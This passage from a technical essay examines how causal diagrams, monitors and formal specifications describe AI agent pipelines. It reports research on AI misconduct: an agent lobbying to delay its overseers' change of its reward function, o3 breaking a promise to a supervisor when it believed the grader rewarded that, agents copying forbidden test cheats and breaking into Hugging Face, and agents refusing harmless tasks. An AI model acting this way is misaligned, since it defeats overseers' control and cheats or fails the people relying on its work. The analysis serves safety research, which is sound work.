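Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering when an agent is present in a system*, make this the definition of an agent: a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. In their example, a mouse on an icy floor goes left or right in search of cheese, and sometimes slips and ends up on the opposite side. Suppose the cheese is on the right 80 per cent of the time and the mouse slips 10 per cent of the time. If it chooses right, it finds the cheese with probability

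$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74,$$

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.26. On a floor where it slipped 90 per cent of the time, these figures would swap, and a mouse that knew the floor would choose left. A clockwork mouse that always goes right would not change.

To represent such changes, Kenton and colleagues pair every variable with a *mechanism* variable, which governs how the original variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for the mouse's choice is its policy, the mechanism for its position is the iciness of the floor, and the mechanism for its reward is the distribution of the cheese. An experimenter changes one mechanism and checks whether a second one changes in response, while holding the rest fixed.

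The mouse's policy responds to both the iciness and the cheese. It would stop responding to the iciness if the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got cheese, but its response to the cheese doesn't depend on any further effect of the cheese. Kenton and colleagues call this second kind of link *terminal*. Their algorithm marks a variable as a decision if a terminal link enters its mechanism, and as a utility if a terminal link leaves its mechanism. An analyst can then find the decision and utility nodes by experiment instead of assuming them.

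In the example pipeline, the test's result depends on when the experimenter intervenes. Suppose the developers replace an accurate checker with one that passes confident wrong answers, then train the combiner again. The combiner should switch from right answers to confident wrong ones. If they instead rewarded answers that the checker fails, the combiner should learn to write failing answers. So the combiner and its training process together pass the test.

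After deployment, the combiner's prompt contains only the question, the subquestions and the subanswers, and the scaffold discards failed attempts. Changing the checker therefore doesn't change what the combiner receives, or the distribution of its answers to a given prompt. The combiner fails the test for agency, as would any other frozen model in its position, whatever its goals. If the test allows the checker to be changed before training, the frozen model still counts as an agent, because training with a different checker would produce a different combiner.

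Whether a frozen model can adapt to the new checker also depends on the scaffold. In the loop that Anthropic's guide describes, the evaluator's feedback goes back to the writer. The model could then adapt within a single run, because the new checker's feedback would appear in its prompt.

Shared weights also complicate the test, which requires an experimenter to change one mechanism while holding the others fixed. In many pipelines a single model plays every role, with a different prompt for each, so the same weights are part of every call's mechanism. Even if developers reward only the combiner's output, training can change how the splitter divides questions and how the checker grades answers. An experimenter who altered the reward might see all four roles respond and mark all four as decisions, although the change in the splitter could be a side effect that earns no reward. The earlier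 diagram of the combiner, which held the checker fixed, is accurate only if the checker runs on a separate copy of the model that the developers don't train.

Once the developers freeze the weights, the calls can affect one another only through text. An analyst can still treat them as one agent with one policy, but the calls don't necessarily cooperate. A splitter call could help the combiner get a pass only if the model, when prompted to split a question, accounted for what the later calls would do.

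### Two agents with one diagram

A diagram of a system can leave out what matters about it, even when the system is built to maximise a reward. In *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, Holtman (2020) designed a safety layer for an agent whose reward function people can replace through an input terminal. In a simulation, the agent runs a car factory for 25 steps. At first, each petrol car is worth 2 and each electric car is worth 1. After the sixth step, people upload a new function under which each petrol car is worth −2. In each step, the agent can build ten cars, or it can build nine petrol cars and use the remaining resources to lobby for a delay.

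Suppose two steps of lobbying delay the change by one step. If we ignore the discount on later rewards, the agent loses 4 in reward by lobbying, because it builds two fewer petrol cars. It gains 10 from the delay, because it spends one more step earning 20 from petrol cars instead of 10 from electric ones. The ordinary agent therefore lobbies, and if its lobbying is powerful enough, the people never make the change.

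The safety layer compensates the agent when the reward function changes. If $p$ is the old function and $i$ the new one, the agent receives

$$V^*_{p} - V^*_{i},$$

the future reward that it could have expected under the old function minus what it can expect under the new one. A delay then gains it nothing, and in this simulation it never lobbies.

Holtman drew a causal influence diagram of the agent with the safety layer and found that it fits the agent without the layer just as well. The layer's compensation changes the reward function but adds no arrow to the diagram, so any test that uses only the diagram must give the same result for both agents, although only one of them lobbies. A full structural model would distinguish them because it includes the reward function, but nobody can write down the function a trained language model is supposed to be maximising.

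The test that Kenton and colleagues propose would also distinguish the two agents. The ordinary agent changes its behaviour when lobbying becomes more effective. Holtman proves that, if the terminal is suitably isolated, the agent with the layer behaves the same way regardless of who or what controls the terminal's future signals. That agent can still lobby, however. In a second simulation, people could disable the petrol equipment if the factory kept building unwanted cars, and the agent lobbied when it had moderate power to delay those people. In another simulation, it stopped production to build petrol equipment that it never used, because it plans as if the change will never come.

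In *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) separates causal models of agents, which label some variables as decisions and others as utilities, from causal models of incentives, which use those labels to define which variables an agent would gain by influencing. If the labels are wrong, the conclusions about incentives have no basis. The thesis includes no experiments on AI systems, so it doesn't establish that trained models resemble its optimal agents.

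One of its concepts, the *impact incentive*, covers any influence that comes with optimal behaviour, including side effects that don't benefit the agent. The thesis also proves that an AI system will not harm a human overseer if the system is obedient and cautious and the overseer is vigilant. Obedience and caution are properties of behaviour, so developers would have to establish them by some means other than drawing a graph.

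### Models that respond to their grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) came close to running the causal test on language models. They changed a model's beliefs about its grader, the process that scores its outputs, without changing the grader. They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends causally on those beliefs.

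Two copies of a model were trained on invented articles, memos and other documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed. The documents describe what each party wants but not how models behave, so the copies have no behavior to imitate. The conflict is necessary because a model that learns only what the grader rewards may infer that users want the same thing, and do it for their sake.

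Let $R_1$ be the rate of some behaviour when the grader favours it and the other party opposes it, and $R_2$ the rate when these preferences are reversed. The measure is

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1 - R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1 - R_2}.$$

In one test, the model could complete a task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A version of OpenAI's o3 from early in a reinforcement learning run without safety training broke the promise 40 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 24 per cent if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a version from late in the same run, the rates were 87 and 9 per cent, so $\Delta$ rose from about 0.7 to 4.2. Over 14 coding tests, the models also increasingly followed the grader's preferences on matters of style, such as which quotation marks to use, while their preferences between the other parties changed comparatively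 little.

An analyst who used a reward node would have predicted the late model's behaviour, including its willingness to act against its developers' wishes. The prediction is much weaker for the early model, so the fiction that the model pursues a grader's approval became more accurate during training. The analyst also needs to know which grader the model believes is scoring it. If the model thinks that nobody is grading, assuming that it pursues a grader's approval yields no prediction, and Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seekers to behave least reliably in those conditions.

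The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a course participant writing as vigji (2026) repeated the method on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning.

*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward-seeking from *reward hacking*, which means earning a high reward through actions the designers didn't intend. A well-known program that steered a boat in circles to collect points was hacking its reward, although it had no concept of reward. A model that declines to rig a test because a grader might notice is seeking reward without hacking it. An influence diagram can represent both the boat program and the model as maximisers, but only the model would change its behaviour if it learned that the grader had changed.

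Meinke, who took part in the o3 study, considers reward-seeking common among current models and cites agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Training had surely never rewarded that break-in, so Meinke thinks the agents worked out that it would help them score highly. If so, the case supports the intentional stance, because a list of previously rewarded habits wouldn't have included the attack.

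### Traits that spread without an incentive

Training can also change a model in ways unrelated to what the model would gain. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework treats reinforcement learning as a process that selects among behaviours, so it applies whether or not the model has goals.

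*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) does this with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, if each round of training makes outputs more common in proportion to their reward $w$, the average level of a trait $z$ changes by

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w}.$$

Suppose half of the combiner's answers sound confident. The checker does not assess tone, but confident answers are right more often, so 60 per cent of them pass, compared with 40 per cent of the others. The average reward is 0.5 and the covariance between confident tone and reward is 0.05, so one round raises the share of confident answers from 50 to 60 per cent.

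An accurate diagram of this case has no arrow from wording to verdict, which correctly implies that the combiner has no incentive to sound confident. Training can still change its tone. In a small simulation, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* found that a trait that played no part in the reward became more common when it accompanied high-quality actions and less common when it accompanied poor ones. A missing path therefore rules out an incentive for a trait, but the trait can still become more or less common during training, and the combiner's tone could mislead users with or without an incentive.

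Reward-seeking may also spread in this way. Højmark and colleagues note that working out what a grader will score highly earns reward in many environments, while a narrower habit earns it in only some. In the toy mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, more varied training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it was very improbable at the start. If real training works similarly, the diagrams' central assumption will become more accurate as developers train models on more kinds of task.

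### Agents that copy a teammate's cheat

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied released models with fixed weights, so they received no reward during the experiments. The agents solved programming problems with one faulty test that only a forbidden cheat could pass. Working alone, 7 per cent of agents using gpt-5.6-luna cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94 per cent of those that saw an accepted cheat then cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

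A simple reward node would not have predicted this difference. An ideal decider that wanted only to have its code accepted would find the cheat by itself and use it with or without teammates. If it also gave enough weight to the rule, it would never cheat, even after a teammate did, because the teammate's cheat wouldn't change the rule. The analyst can partly account for the difference by treating the record as information about what the grader accepts. Two results support this. With an empty record, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated after reading one sentence explaining that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams whose instructions omitted that sentence. When the record included a line about an audit reversing the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent.

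But 68 per cent is still a large share for a cheat that no longer counted. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, which was almost always labelled "rejected". Agents also copied a cheat more often when it appeared as a teammate's work (84 of 84) than when the same code appeared as their own earlier attempt (72 of 84). If acceptance were their only goal, it should have made no difference who wrote the code.

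These results are easier to explain if the model call is treated as a distribution over outputs that depends on the prompt. The record contains code that passes a test every correct solution fails, and language models readily reuse solutions they have been shown. Vaid considers both this explanation and the idea that an accepted cheat acts as permission, and the experiments partly support each. Neither explains the differences between models. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time.

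A follow-up experiment suggests that the tendency depended mainly on the text in the conversation. The agents then got a new problem with an empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation, 70 per cent cheated, compared with 32 per cent of those whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 per cent. The weights were the same throughout, so an analyst who wants to identify a decision-maker here has to treat the model and its prompt as one unit. Factored pipelines give each answerer a new context, which should limit this carry-over.

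### A model that draws its own diagram

*Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* describes a method in which a language model builds an influence diagram of its task before acting. The model calls functions that add nodes and arrows, and a program checks the graph for cycles and disconnected parts. The scaffold then puts the graph at the start of the prompt as a list of nodes and arrows, and the prompt includes instructions for the model to find its current position in the graph and consider where each action would lead.

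Agents became more cautious with this method. On 4,050 test cases involving risky code, GPT-4o refused 47 per cent and carried out the harmful action in 42 per cent. With an existing safety prompt, the figures were 31 and 54 per cent, and with neither, they were 18 and 70 per cent. But agents using GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet also completed up to 14 per cent fewer harmless phone tasks, mainly because they asked for permission before reading text messages.

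This is evidence about prompting. The utility nodes contain goals the model wrote down, such as being helpful and safe, rather than the rewards that shaped its weights. The method doesn't compute an optimal policy or apply a graphical criterion, and the model can ignore the graph. Any prompt that made the model list the likely consequences might work just as well. Researchers could check this by giving some agents the same nodes with the arrows scrambled. If those agents did worse, that would show that models can use causal diagrams, but it wouldn't establish that the diagrams describe the models themselves.

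### An experiment on the combiner

A decisive experiment would vary the checker used to train the combiner separately from the checker the combiner believes it faces. Developers would train one copy of a model against the discerning checker and another against the easily impressed one. They would then make two versions of each copy and, without further reward, train them on invented documents, as in the o3 study. One version would learn that the discerning checker will judge its answers, and the other that the easily impressed checker will. Both sets of documents would also say that users want correct answers.

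| Trained against | Believes it faces | Answer if it pursues passes | Answer if it repeats rewarded habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discerning | Discerning | right | right |
| Discerning | Easily impressed | confident but wrong | right |
| Easily impressed | Discerning | right | confident but wrong |
| Easily impressed | Easily impressed | confident but wrong | confident but wrong |

The second row is the most informative because a combiner that switches to wrong answers there can't be trying to help the users, and its training never rewarded those answers. In the third row, a combiner that switches to right answers might be doing so to help the users. The developers could make the test harder by inventing a checker that passes only answers with a feature neither copy produced in training, such as a closing list of sources, and telling the model that users dislike that feature.

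Repeating the experiment on the splitter would show whether the assumption extends to a call whose text reaches the checker only through the answerers and the combiner. If the splitter also changed its subquestions to suit the checker it expected, the diagram of the deployed pipeline would need a decision node for it too. If only the combiner adapted, one decision node would be enough. If neither adapted, the reward node would belong only in the diagram of their training.

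## Whether formal symbols can stand for what text means

Some code has to decide whether a pass has occurred, even if the combiner doesn't require one. The checker returns text, and the scaffold turns that text into a verdict in a diagram, a weight in a probabilistic program, a `CheckedAnswer` or the event "pass" in a trace. *Grounding* is the step of deciding which formal symbol, if any, a piece of text or an event makes true. Proofs about types and traces take the result of this step as given, so they can't reveal a mistake in it.

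For temporal logic, a *labelling function* $L$ assigns each event the set of propositions that are true of it. A monitor uses some practical labeller $\hat L$ instead. With $\models$ for "satisfies", the monitor establishes the statement on the left, and the developer wants the one on the right:

$$\hat L(e_1), \dots, \hat L(e_n) \models \varphi \qquad\qquad L(e_1), \dots, L(e_n) \models \varphi.$$

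If the two labellers agree on every event, the statements are equivalent. Otherwise, a correct monitor can give a wrong verdict.

### Exact events and judgements about content

The scaffold can label some events without error. It runs the send tool itself, so it has the tool's name and arguments, which are all that a rule against sending twice needs. Guarantees about such events hold if the scaffold's code is correct. Other labels depend on what text means, such as whether an answer is true, whether a source supports it, or whether a customer's message amounts to consent. A guarantee that uses one of these labels is only as reliable as the labeller.

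The word "pass" can hide this difference. The checker returning "pass" for an answer is an exact event, but the answer being correct is a judgement about content. The rule that people care about needs both of these statements:

$$\underbrace{\text{send}(q,a) \to \mathbf{O}\,\text{pass}(q,a)}_{\text{provable from the scaffold's code}} \qquad \underbrace{\text{pass}(q,a) \to \text{correct}(q,a)}_{\text{depends on the checker model}}$$

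Suppose the checker returns "pass" for a wrong answer. The library creates a `CheckedAnswer`, as its type allows, and the monitor records a pass. The scaffold then sends the answer, and neither the type checker nor the monitor reports an error. In the earlier numerical case, 27 per cent of runs deliver a wrong answer, and all of them satisfy the formula.

For some judgements, nobody has written down what makes a label correct. In a survey of 121 works relevant to formal fact-checking, Kekatos and colleagues found that automated systems routinely produce justifications, but without a stated criterion for when the evidence entails them. None of the works formally specified how to turn a public statement into a checkable claim. "Unemployment has fallen", for example, has no definite truth value until someone specifies the country, the period and the measure. A proposition called "supported"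 has the same problem if its author hasn't stated which reading of the answer the evidence must support.

### Ways to assign a label

The safest choice is to write rules only about exact events, but this excludes many of the rules that people want. Redesigning the system can make some of these rules possible to write. For example, an airline agent could display a proposed booking change beside a confirm button. A rule requiring consent could then check for a click recorded with the booking's details, although the click wouldn't establish that the customer read them.

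A deterministic parser is ordinary code that always maps the same text to the same label, so its mistakes are easy to reproduce and fix. Parsers work well for narrow formats. If the scaffold accepts only the single word "pass" and treats every other reply as a fail, "I can't pass this" no longer produces a checked answer. But parsers do badly on free text. For example, the keyword test in Concordat would accept "yes, but not that one".

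A model can label paraphrases that a parser would miss, but it can mislabel any input, and an attacker may be able to influence it through the text it labels. *Jev Meets the Trolley Problem* (Landes, 2026) describes a new class of "decision models" that return a choice with a probability instead of words, often far more cheaply than a large language model. Their output needs no parsing, but the choice can still be wrong.

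Asking a person adds cost and delay to every run. It suits rare, consequential actions such as large refunds better than the hundreds of routine messages an agent handles in a day. People also disagree with each other. In a study of research proposals, described below, they disagreed almost as often as they would by chance.

### How labelling errors add up

Suppose a monitor has to label 20 events and gets each one right with probability 0.98, independently of the others. The probability that all 20 labels are right is

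$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67.$$

A labeller that sounds very accurate therefore makes at least one mistake in a third of runs. To get all 20 labels right in 95 per cent of runs, it would have to label each event correctly about 99.74 per cent of the time.

Real errors often share a cause, such as a phrase that the labeller always misreads. In the extreme case, all 20 labels are right in 98 per cent of runs and all 20 are wrong in the rest. The average is 0.4 errors per run, the same as if each label were independently wrong 2 per cent of the time, so a developer who measures only accuracy per event can't tell the two cases apart.

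The harm also depends on which way the labeller errs. In the example pipeline, a false fail triggers another attempt or, on the third attempt, loses the answer, while a false pass can deliver a wrong answer. For a rule that forbids something, such as revealing a customer's address, missing a disclosure hides a violation, while wrongly detecting one raises a false alarm. If the labeller wrongly detects a disclosure in 2 per cent of harmless messages, it flags about a third of harmless 20-message runs. If one run in a hundred contains a real disclosure, only about 3 per cent of flagged runs contain one, even if the labeller catches every real disclosure.

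### Models as judges of research

Some pipelines use a model to decide whether a research idea is worth pursuing. A specification could represent this judgement as one proposition, "promising", that must hold before an agent may spend money on an experiment. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well models make such judgements about AI safety research.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers scored them, with four assigned to each question. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale and reported strong confidence. A model has to pick the proposal that this researcher preferred.

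Other researchers' scores implied the same preference 77 per cent of the time. The models ranged from about 41 to 60 per cent, where guessing would get 50. The best, Fable 5, was only narrowly above chance. It scored 48 per cent at its lowest reasoning effort and 60 at its highest, so a developer who tests a judge at one effort level and uses it at another may be testing a worse or better judge than the one in use.

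Two of the models' biases matter for logic. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of the proposals, some models' stated probabilities moved by up to 25 percentage points. A relation such as "x is better than y" shouldn't depend on which proposal comes first in the prompt, and a developer can test whether it does without knowing which proposal is better. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the research question, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points in a test of only 18 pairs.

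The human results show a deeper difficulty, which is that researchers didn't always mean the same thing by "promising". They agreed with each other 53 per cent of the time before discussion, which is close to chance, and 49 per cent afterwards. Agreement reached 68 per cent only among the 65 of 353 judgements made with strong confidence after discussion. About 17 per cent of disagreements arose because one researcher had misread the proposal, which rereading can fix. Another 21 per cent arose because the researchers weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently when judging what was promising.

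Anthropic explains in its summary of the study that human judgement has to serve as the ground truth for tasks this hard to verify. A reader of the *TASTE* post on LessWrong objected that the humans had only about ten minutes per proposal and that Fable 5 used few tokens and no web search. The published schedule does come to ten minutes per proposal, so careful experts might do better than the 77 per cent, and the models might also improve with more time and tools.

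The benchmark measures agreement with experts, not whether the proposed experiments would succeed. A specification that uses the word "promising" should state which of these it means, because a model may judge one reliably but not the other.

Changing the prompt can reduce one kind of error but increase the other. *SoundnessBench* (2026) had models judge whether research proposals were sound and compared their verdicts with experts'. With a standard prompt, LLaMA-3.3-70B accepted every proposal that the experts considered sound, but also 94.6 per cent of those they considered unsound. With a harsher prompt, it accepted only 44.4 per cent of the unsound proposals, but also only 74.4 per cent of the sound ones. If half of all proposals were sound, sound ones would make up about 63 per cent of those accepted with the harsher prompt, compared with 51 per cent with the standard prompt.

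### Translating a rule from English

Even with perfect labels, a monitor can enforce the wrong formula, because most rules start as sentences in a policy document and someone has to translate them into formulas. According to *Learning-Infused Formal Reasoning* (Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, 2026), this is hard because requirements are ambiguous and omit context that readers take for granted. Developers increasingly use language models to do the translation.

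*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) tested six models on 15 requirements from real software documents. Each model translated each requirement five times, and Newcomb and Ochoa judged all 450 formulas by hand. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) used a larger and more artificial test. Software generated 1,475 formulas and turned them into stilted English by fixed rules, then three models paraphrased the results, which gave 5,900 pairs of sentence and formula. A translation counted as correct only if it was logically equivalent to the original formula.

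The propositions in that test were placeholders such as "prop_1", so the models didn't have to match phrases to propositions. In a second test, the sentences were instructions to a robot moving among coloured regions, and the model had to work out which proposition each phrase referred to. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) also supplied a context that defined the propositions, but used older models.

| Source | Sentences to translate | Correct formulas |
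|---|---|---|
| Newcomb and Ochoa | real software requirements | 63% (GPT 5-mini) to 83% (GPT 5.2) on the first try |
| Bayat and colleagues | generated, with placeholders | 44.5% (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) to 67.7% (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| Bayat and colleagues | robot instructions | 48.4% (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| *NeuroNL2LTL* | requirements with defined propositions | 14.7% (GPT-4o with five examples), 27.8% (purpose-built system) |

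The percentages aren't directly comparable because the sentences differ in difficulty. Bayat and colleagues found that accuracy fell as formulas became more complex, and some of their formulas were far more complex than a typical company rule. Mistakes in the English paraphrases also caused some of the apparent errors. People reviewed the paraphrases that every model had failed on, and their corrections raised average success by about 9 points.

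Grounding seems to be harder than translating logical structure. In *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, English, Walker and colleagues (2025) found that existing systems translated the logical structure of sentences very accurately but struggled to connect the propositions to a particular environment. In *NeuroNL2LTL*, the models failed mainly by writing valid formulas with propositions that didn't match the context or didn't exist. *LTLGuard* (2026) improved small models' results by constraining the output to valid syntax and retrieving relevant examples, but a formula with valid syntax can still have the wrong meaning.

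The formal steps after the translation were much more reliable. Bayat and colleagues built controllers, the programs that steer the robot, from the correct robot formulas that their software supported. The software found a controller for 97 per cent of these formulas, and every controller satisfied its formula. Dantas and colleagues likewise call specification the bottleneck for agent safety. On one benchmark they cite, only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of translations into a language for planning problems had the right meaning.

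One mistake in Newcomb and Ochoa's study is especially easy to overlook. A requirement permitted manual override except under two conditions. GPT 5-mini wrote a formula that permits override when neither condition holds, but the formula doesn't restrict what happens when one does. A system that also allows override at the forbidden times would satisfy it. Across the six models, only 17 per cent of first attempts at this requirement were correct. The equivalent mistake for the example pipeline is to translate "send an answer only if it has passed" as

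$$\mathbf{G}(\text{pass} \to \mathbf{F}\,\text{send}),$$

which requires the scaffold to send something after every pass but also lets it send answers that failed.

The models also chose poor propositions. Some defined "connection successful" and "connection unsuccessful" as two separate symbols, so a labeller could mark both as true of the same event. Repeating the translation and looking for agreement is also a poor way to catch mistakes. GPT 5.2 was the most accurate model on the first try but the least consistent, partly because it expressed the same rule in different ways.

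A proof that code fits its annotation doesn't show that the annotation fully describes what the code is meant to do. Beg and colleagues report success rates of 83 to 95 per cent when automated tools tried to verify annotations that models had written for C programs. But if a model annotates a sorting function with "returns a list of the same length", the proof succeeds even if the function returns its input unsorted.

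Bayat and colleagues built a system that turns each formula back into English by fixed rules and asks the user to confirm it, but they haven't yet measured how many errors users catch. Showing people traces may work better than showing them sentences. The discussion of monitors gave two candidate rules, one requiring any earlier pass and the other requiring a pass with no new answer since. A program can search for the shortest trace that one rule allows and the other forbids, which is pass, combine, send. A developer who can't read temporal logic can still say whether that trace should be allowed.

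### Testing the judgement in one place

Defenders of formal specification can accept all of these error rates. They reply that any design requires judging the content of an answer, and that a formal rule confines this judgement to a named component that developers can test. If the only safeguard is a sentence in the prompt asking the model to be careful, the judgement is spread through every call and developers can't measure it separately.

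The example pipeline supports this reply. The code guarantees that every answer goes through the checker, and the checker is a function of a question and an answer. Developers can use questions with known answers to measure how often the checker passes wrong answers, and can replace the checker without changing the formula or the types. In the earlier case, it passes 20 per cent of wrong answers. If a better checker passed only 5 per cent of them and still passed 90 per cent of right ones, the share of runs that deliver a wrong answer would fall from 27 to about 8 per cent. Runs without an answer would rise from 21 to 34 per cent, and developers can calculate this increase before they deploy the new checker.

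This requires correct labels to test against. Arithmetic problems have them, and so do completed experiments. But a test set for the value of research proposals can only record what particular people thought after some amount of discussion.

The test cases must also resemble the inputs the labeller will receive in use. If those inputs change, for example because developers have trained the combiner to get passes, the measured false-pass rate can be far too low. The developers then have to test again on the new answers and on some from people paid to fool the checker.

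Finally, the error rate has to be low enough for the number of labels and the harm a mistake could do. A labeller that is right 98 per cent of the time may be good enough to select runs for a person to review, but it would make an error in a third of 20-event runs, which is too many if the labels trigger irreversible payments. If no available labeller is good enough, the specification can instead refer to an event that the scaffold can record without error, such as "Judge J scored this proposal above 4". A rule that uses this proposition doesn't imply that the proposal is good.

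## Whether a fixed description can cover a system that chooses its own steps

A description can label every event correctly and still be wrong about which events can happen. Developers usually draw a diagram or write a workflow before the system runs, but an agent decides during the run which calls to make. Some descriptions still work because they state rules, such as "send only an answer that has passed", that apply to any sequence of calls. Others depend on a complete list of parts and connections, and one missing connection can invalidate the conclusions drawn from them.

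### A splitter that can keep splitting

Suppose the example's splitter may write any number of subquestions, and each subquestion goes to a further splitter. A question that a splitter leaves whole goes to an answerer:

```
solve(x):
    parts = splitter(x)
    if parts is empty:
        return answerer(x)
    answers = [solve(p) for each p in parts]
    return combiner(x, parts, answers)
```

Each of the three attempts now runs `solve(q)` in place of the old splitter, answerers and combiner. The checker and the send tool are unchanged. This change breaks one rule of the original design, because an answerer receives the user's question if the first splitter does not split it.

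A causal influence diagram needs a node for every variable before the run starts. An analyst could draw the largest tree the scaffold allows and leave some nodes unused. With at most ten parts per question and three levels of splitting, that tree contains 1,111 questions. The graph must also include every arrow that any run could use, and each extra arrow may complete a path that the analyst hoped to rule out. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that changing causal relationships are hard to express in causal diagrams.

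One earlier result still holds whatever the tree looks like. If developers grade an answerer only against a reference for its own question, no path runs from its answer through the verdict to its reward. But if they train one model to both split questions and answer them, and reward it for each subanswer that matches a reference, a path runs from the splitting decision through the subquestions to the reward. The model may then gain by writing hundreds of trivial subquestions.

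Probabilistic programs handle variable structure more easily. PPDL has loops, conditionals and functions, so a model's output can determine how many calls a run makes. In the theorem-proving study by Mandel and colleagues, a single particle made up to 74 repair attempts on one exercise. However, PPDL's semantics assumes that every run returns a value. Suppose that each question splits into three with probability $p$, independently of the others, and otherwise goes to an answerer. The expected number of questions in one attempt is

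$$1 + 3p + (3p)^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 3p} \quad \text{if } 3p < 1.$$

The average is 10 questions at $p = 0.3$ and 25 at $p = 0.32$. At $p = 0.4$ the average is infinite, and about 18 per cent of attempts never end. Real subquestions should get easier at each level, which would lower $p$, but a small change to the splitter's prompt could still multiply the number of questions. Testing depends less on the structure, and the earlier bound from 300 clean runs still applies if the testers count unfinished runs as failures.

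The `CheckedAnswer` type also works as before, because it doesn't refer to the number of subquestions. The types don't limit that number, though, and neither does a limit on nesting, as the loops in $\lambda_A$ showed. *Language-Based Agent Control* leaves guarantees about resources and termination to future work, so the scaffold would have to count the calls as they happen.

A monitor needs the fewest changes. The formula that forbids a send if the combiner has run since the last pass doesn't refer to subquestions, so the same one-bit program still enforces it. The old limit of fifteen model calls would now flag ordinary runs, so the developers would have to choose a new one. A rule requiring every subquestion to have an answer before its combiner runs would have to range over data, and the monitor's memory would grow with the number of open subquestions.

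Message charts are more awkward because Bollig and colleagues fix the set of lifelines in advance, so three workers might have to answer fifty subquestions. Events on one worker's lifeline always have an order, so the chart can't show that two of that worker's answers are independent. An analyst would have to check the inputs to each call to find out.

### Workflows that a model writes

A model can also write the description after the run has started. In ZipperGen, the software that implements the message-chart language of Bollig and colleagues, a planning model can write a workflow for the current task. The planner receives a description of the task, the input values, the names of the available workers, and the types of the actions they can perform. By default, it may write only a fixed sequence of these actions. The developer can also allow branches, loops, or new actions that the planner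 defines.

ZipperGen then parses the text and checks that each action receives inputs of the right type, that each worker has the variables it uses, and that the workflow ends by returning a variable that exists at that point. If a check fails, the planner can try again with the error message. If the workflow passes, ZipperGen projects it into local programs and runs them. The proof of deadlock freedom covers every workflow that passes, so the planner doesn't have to make sure that sends and receives match.

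Bollig and colleagues tested this with a small arithmetic task. The planner had to distribute the calculation of

$$(2 - 4) \times (2 + 3) + \frac{3}{3 - x}$$

over three calculators, for $x = 2$ and $x = 3$. When $x = 3$ the division is impossible, and the instructions defined the whole result as 0. Each model had five runs for each value of $x$, with up to eight attempts per run.

| Model | Workflow valid at first attempt | Valid within eight attempts | Correct result |
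|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| GPT-4o mini and two Qwen2.5 models | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

These models are old, and current ones would probably do better. The useful result is the gap between the last two columns. GPT-4.1 never wrote an invalid workflow, but in four of its five runs with $x = 3$ it replaced only the impossible fraction with 0 and returned −10. Validation can't catch this mistake because the correct and incorrect workflows are both well typed.

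Validation also doesn't check whether a loop ends or whether a workflow is factored. For example, a planner that replaces the splitter has read the user's question, and if it may define new model calls, it could write the whole question into an answerer's prompt. The developer can still enforce the rule about sending by keeping the checker and the send tool in the outer workflow and leaving `send` out of the actions the planner may use. The rule then applies to whatever the planner writes, because a generated workflow can't use the outer workflow's variables or workers and returns only its declared result. This isolation doesn't contain the effects of actions that change files or call outside services.

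### What a configuration file leaves out

Many developers already have a configuration file that lists their agent's model, prompt and tools. Liu tested how much of an agent such files describe. Liu collected 2,225 files from GitHub, partly by scanning 17 large repositories, which yielded 835 valid agent configurations in six formats. A *lint* tool, which looks for likely mistakes without running anything, then checked each one against the rules of $\lambda_A$.

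The tool flagged 786 of the 835 configurations (94.1 per cent) as structurally incomplete, meaning that the file alone doesn't define a well-formed program in the calculus. The most common fault, in 483 files, was the lack of a tool for ending the agent's loop. Another 282 findings were for an empty system prompt, and 51 were for a missing model.

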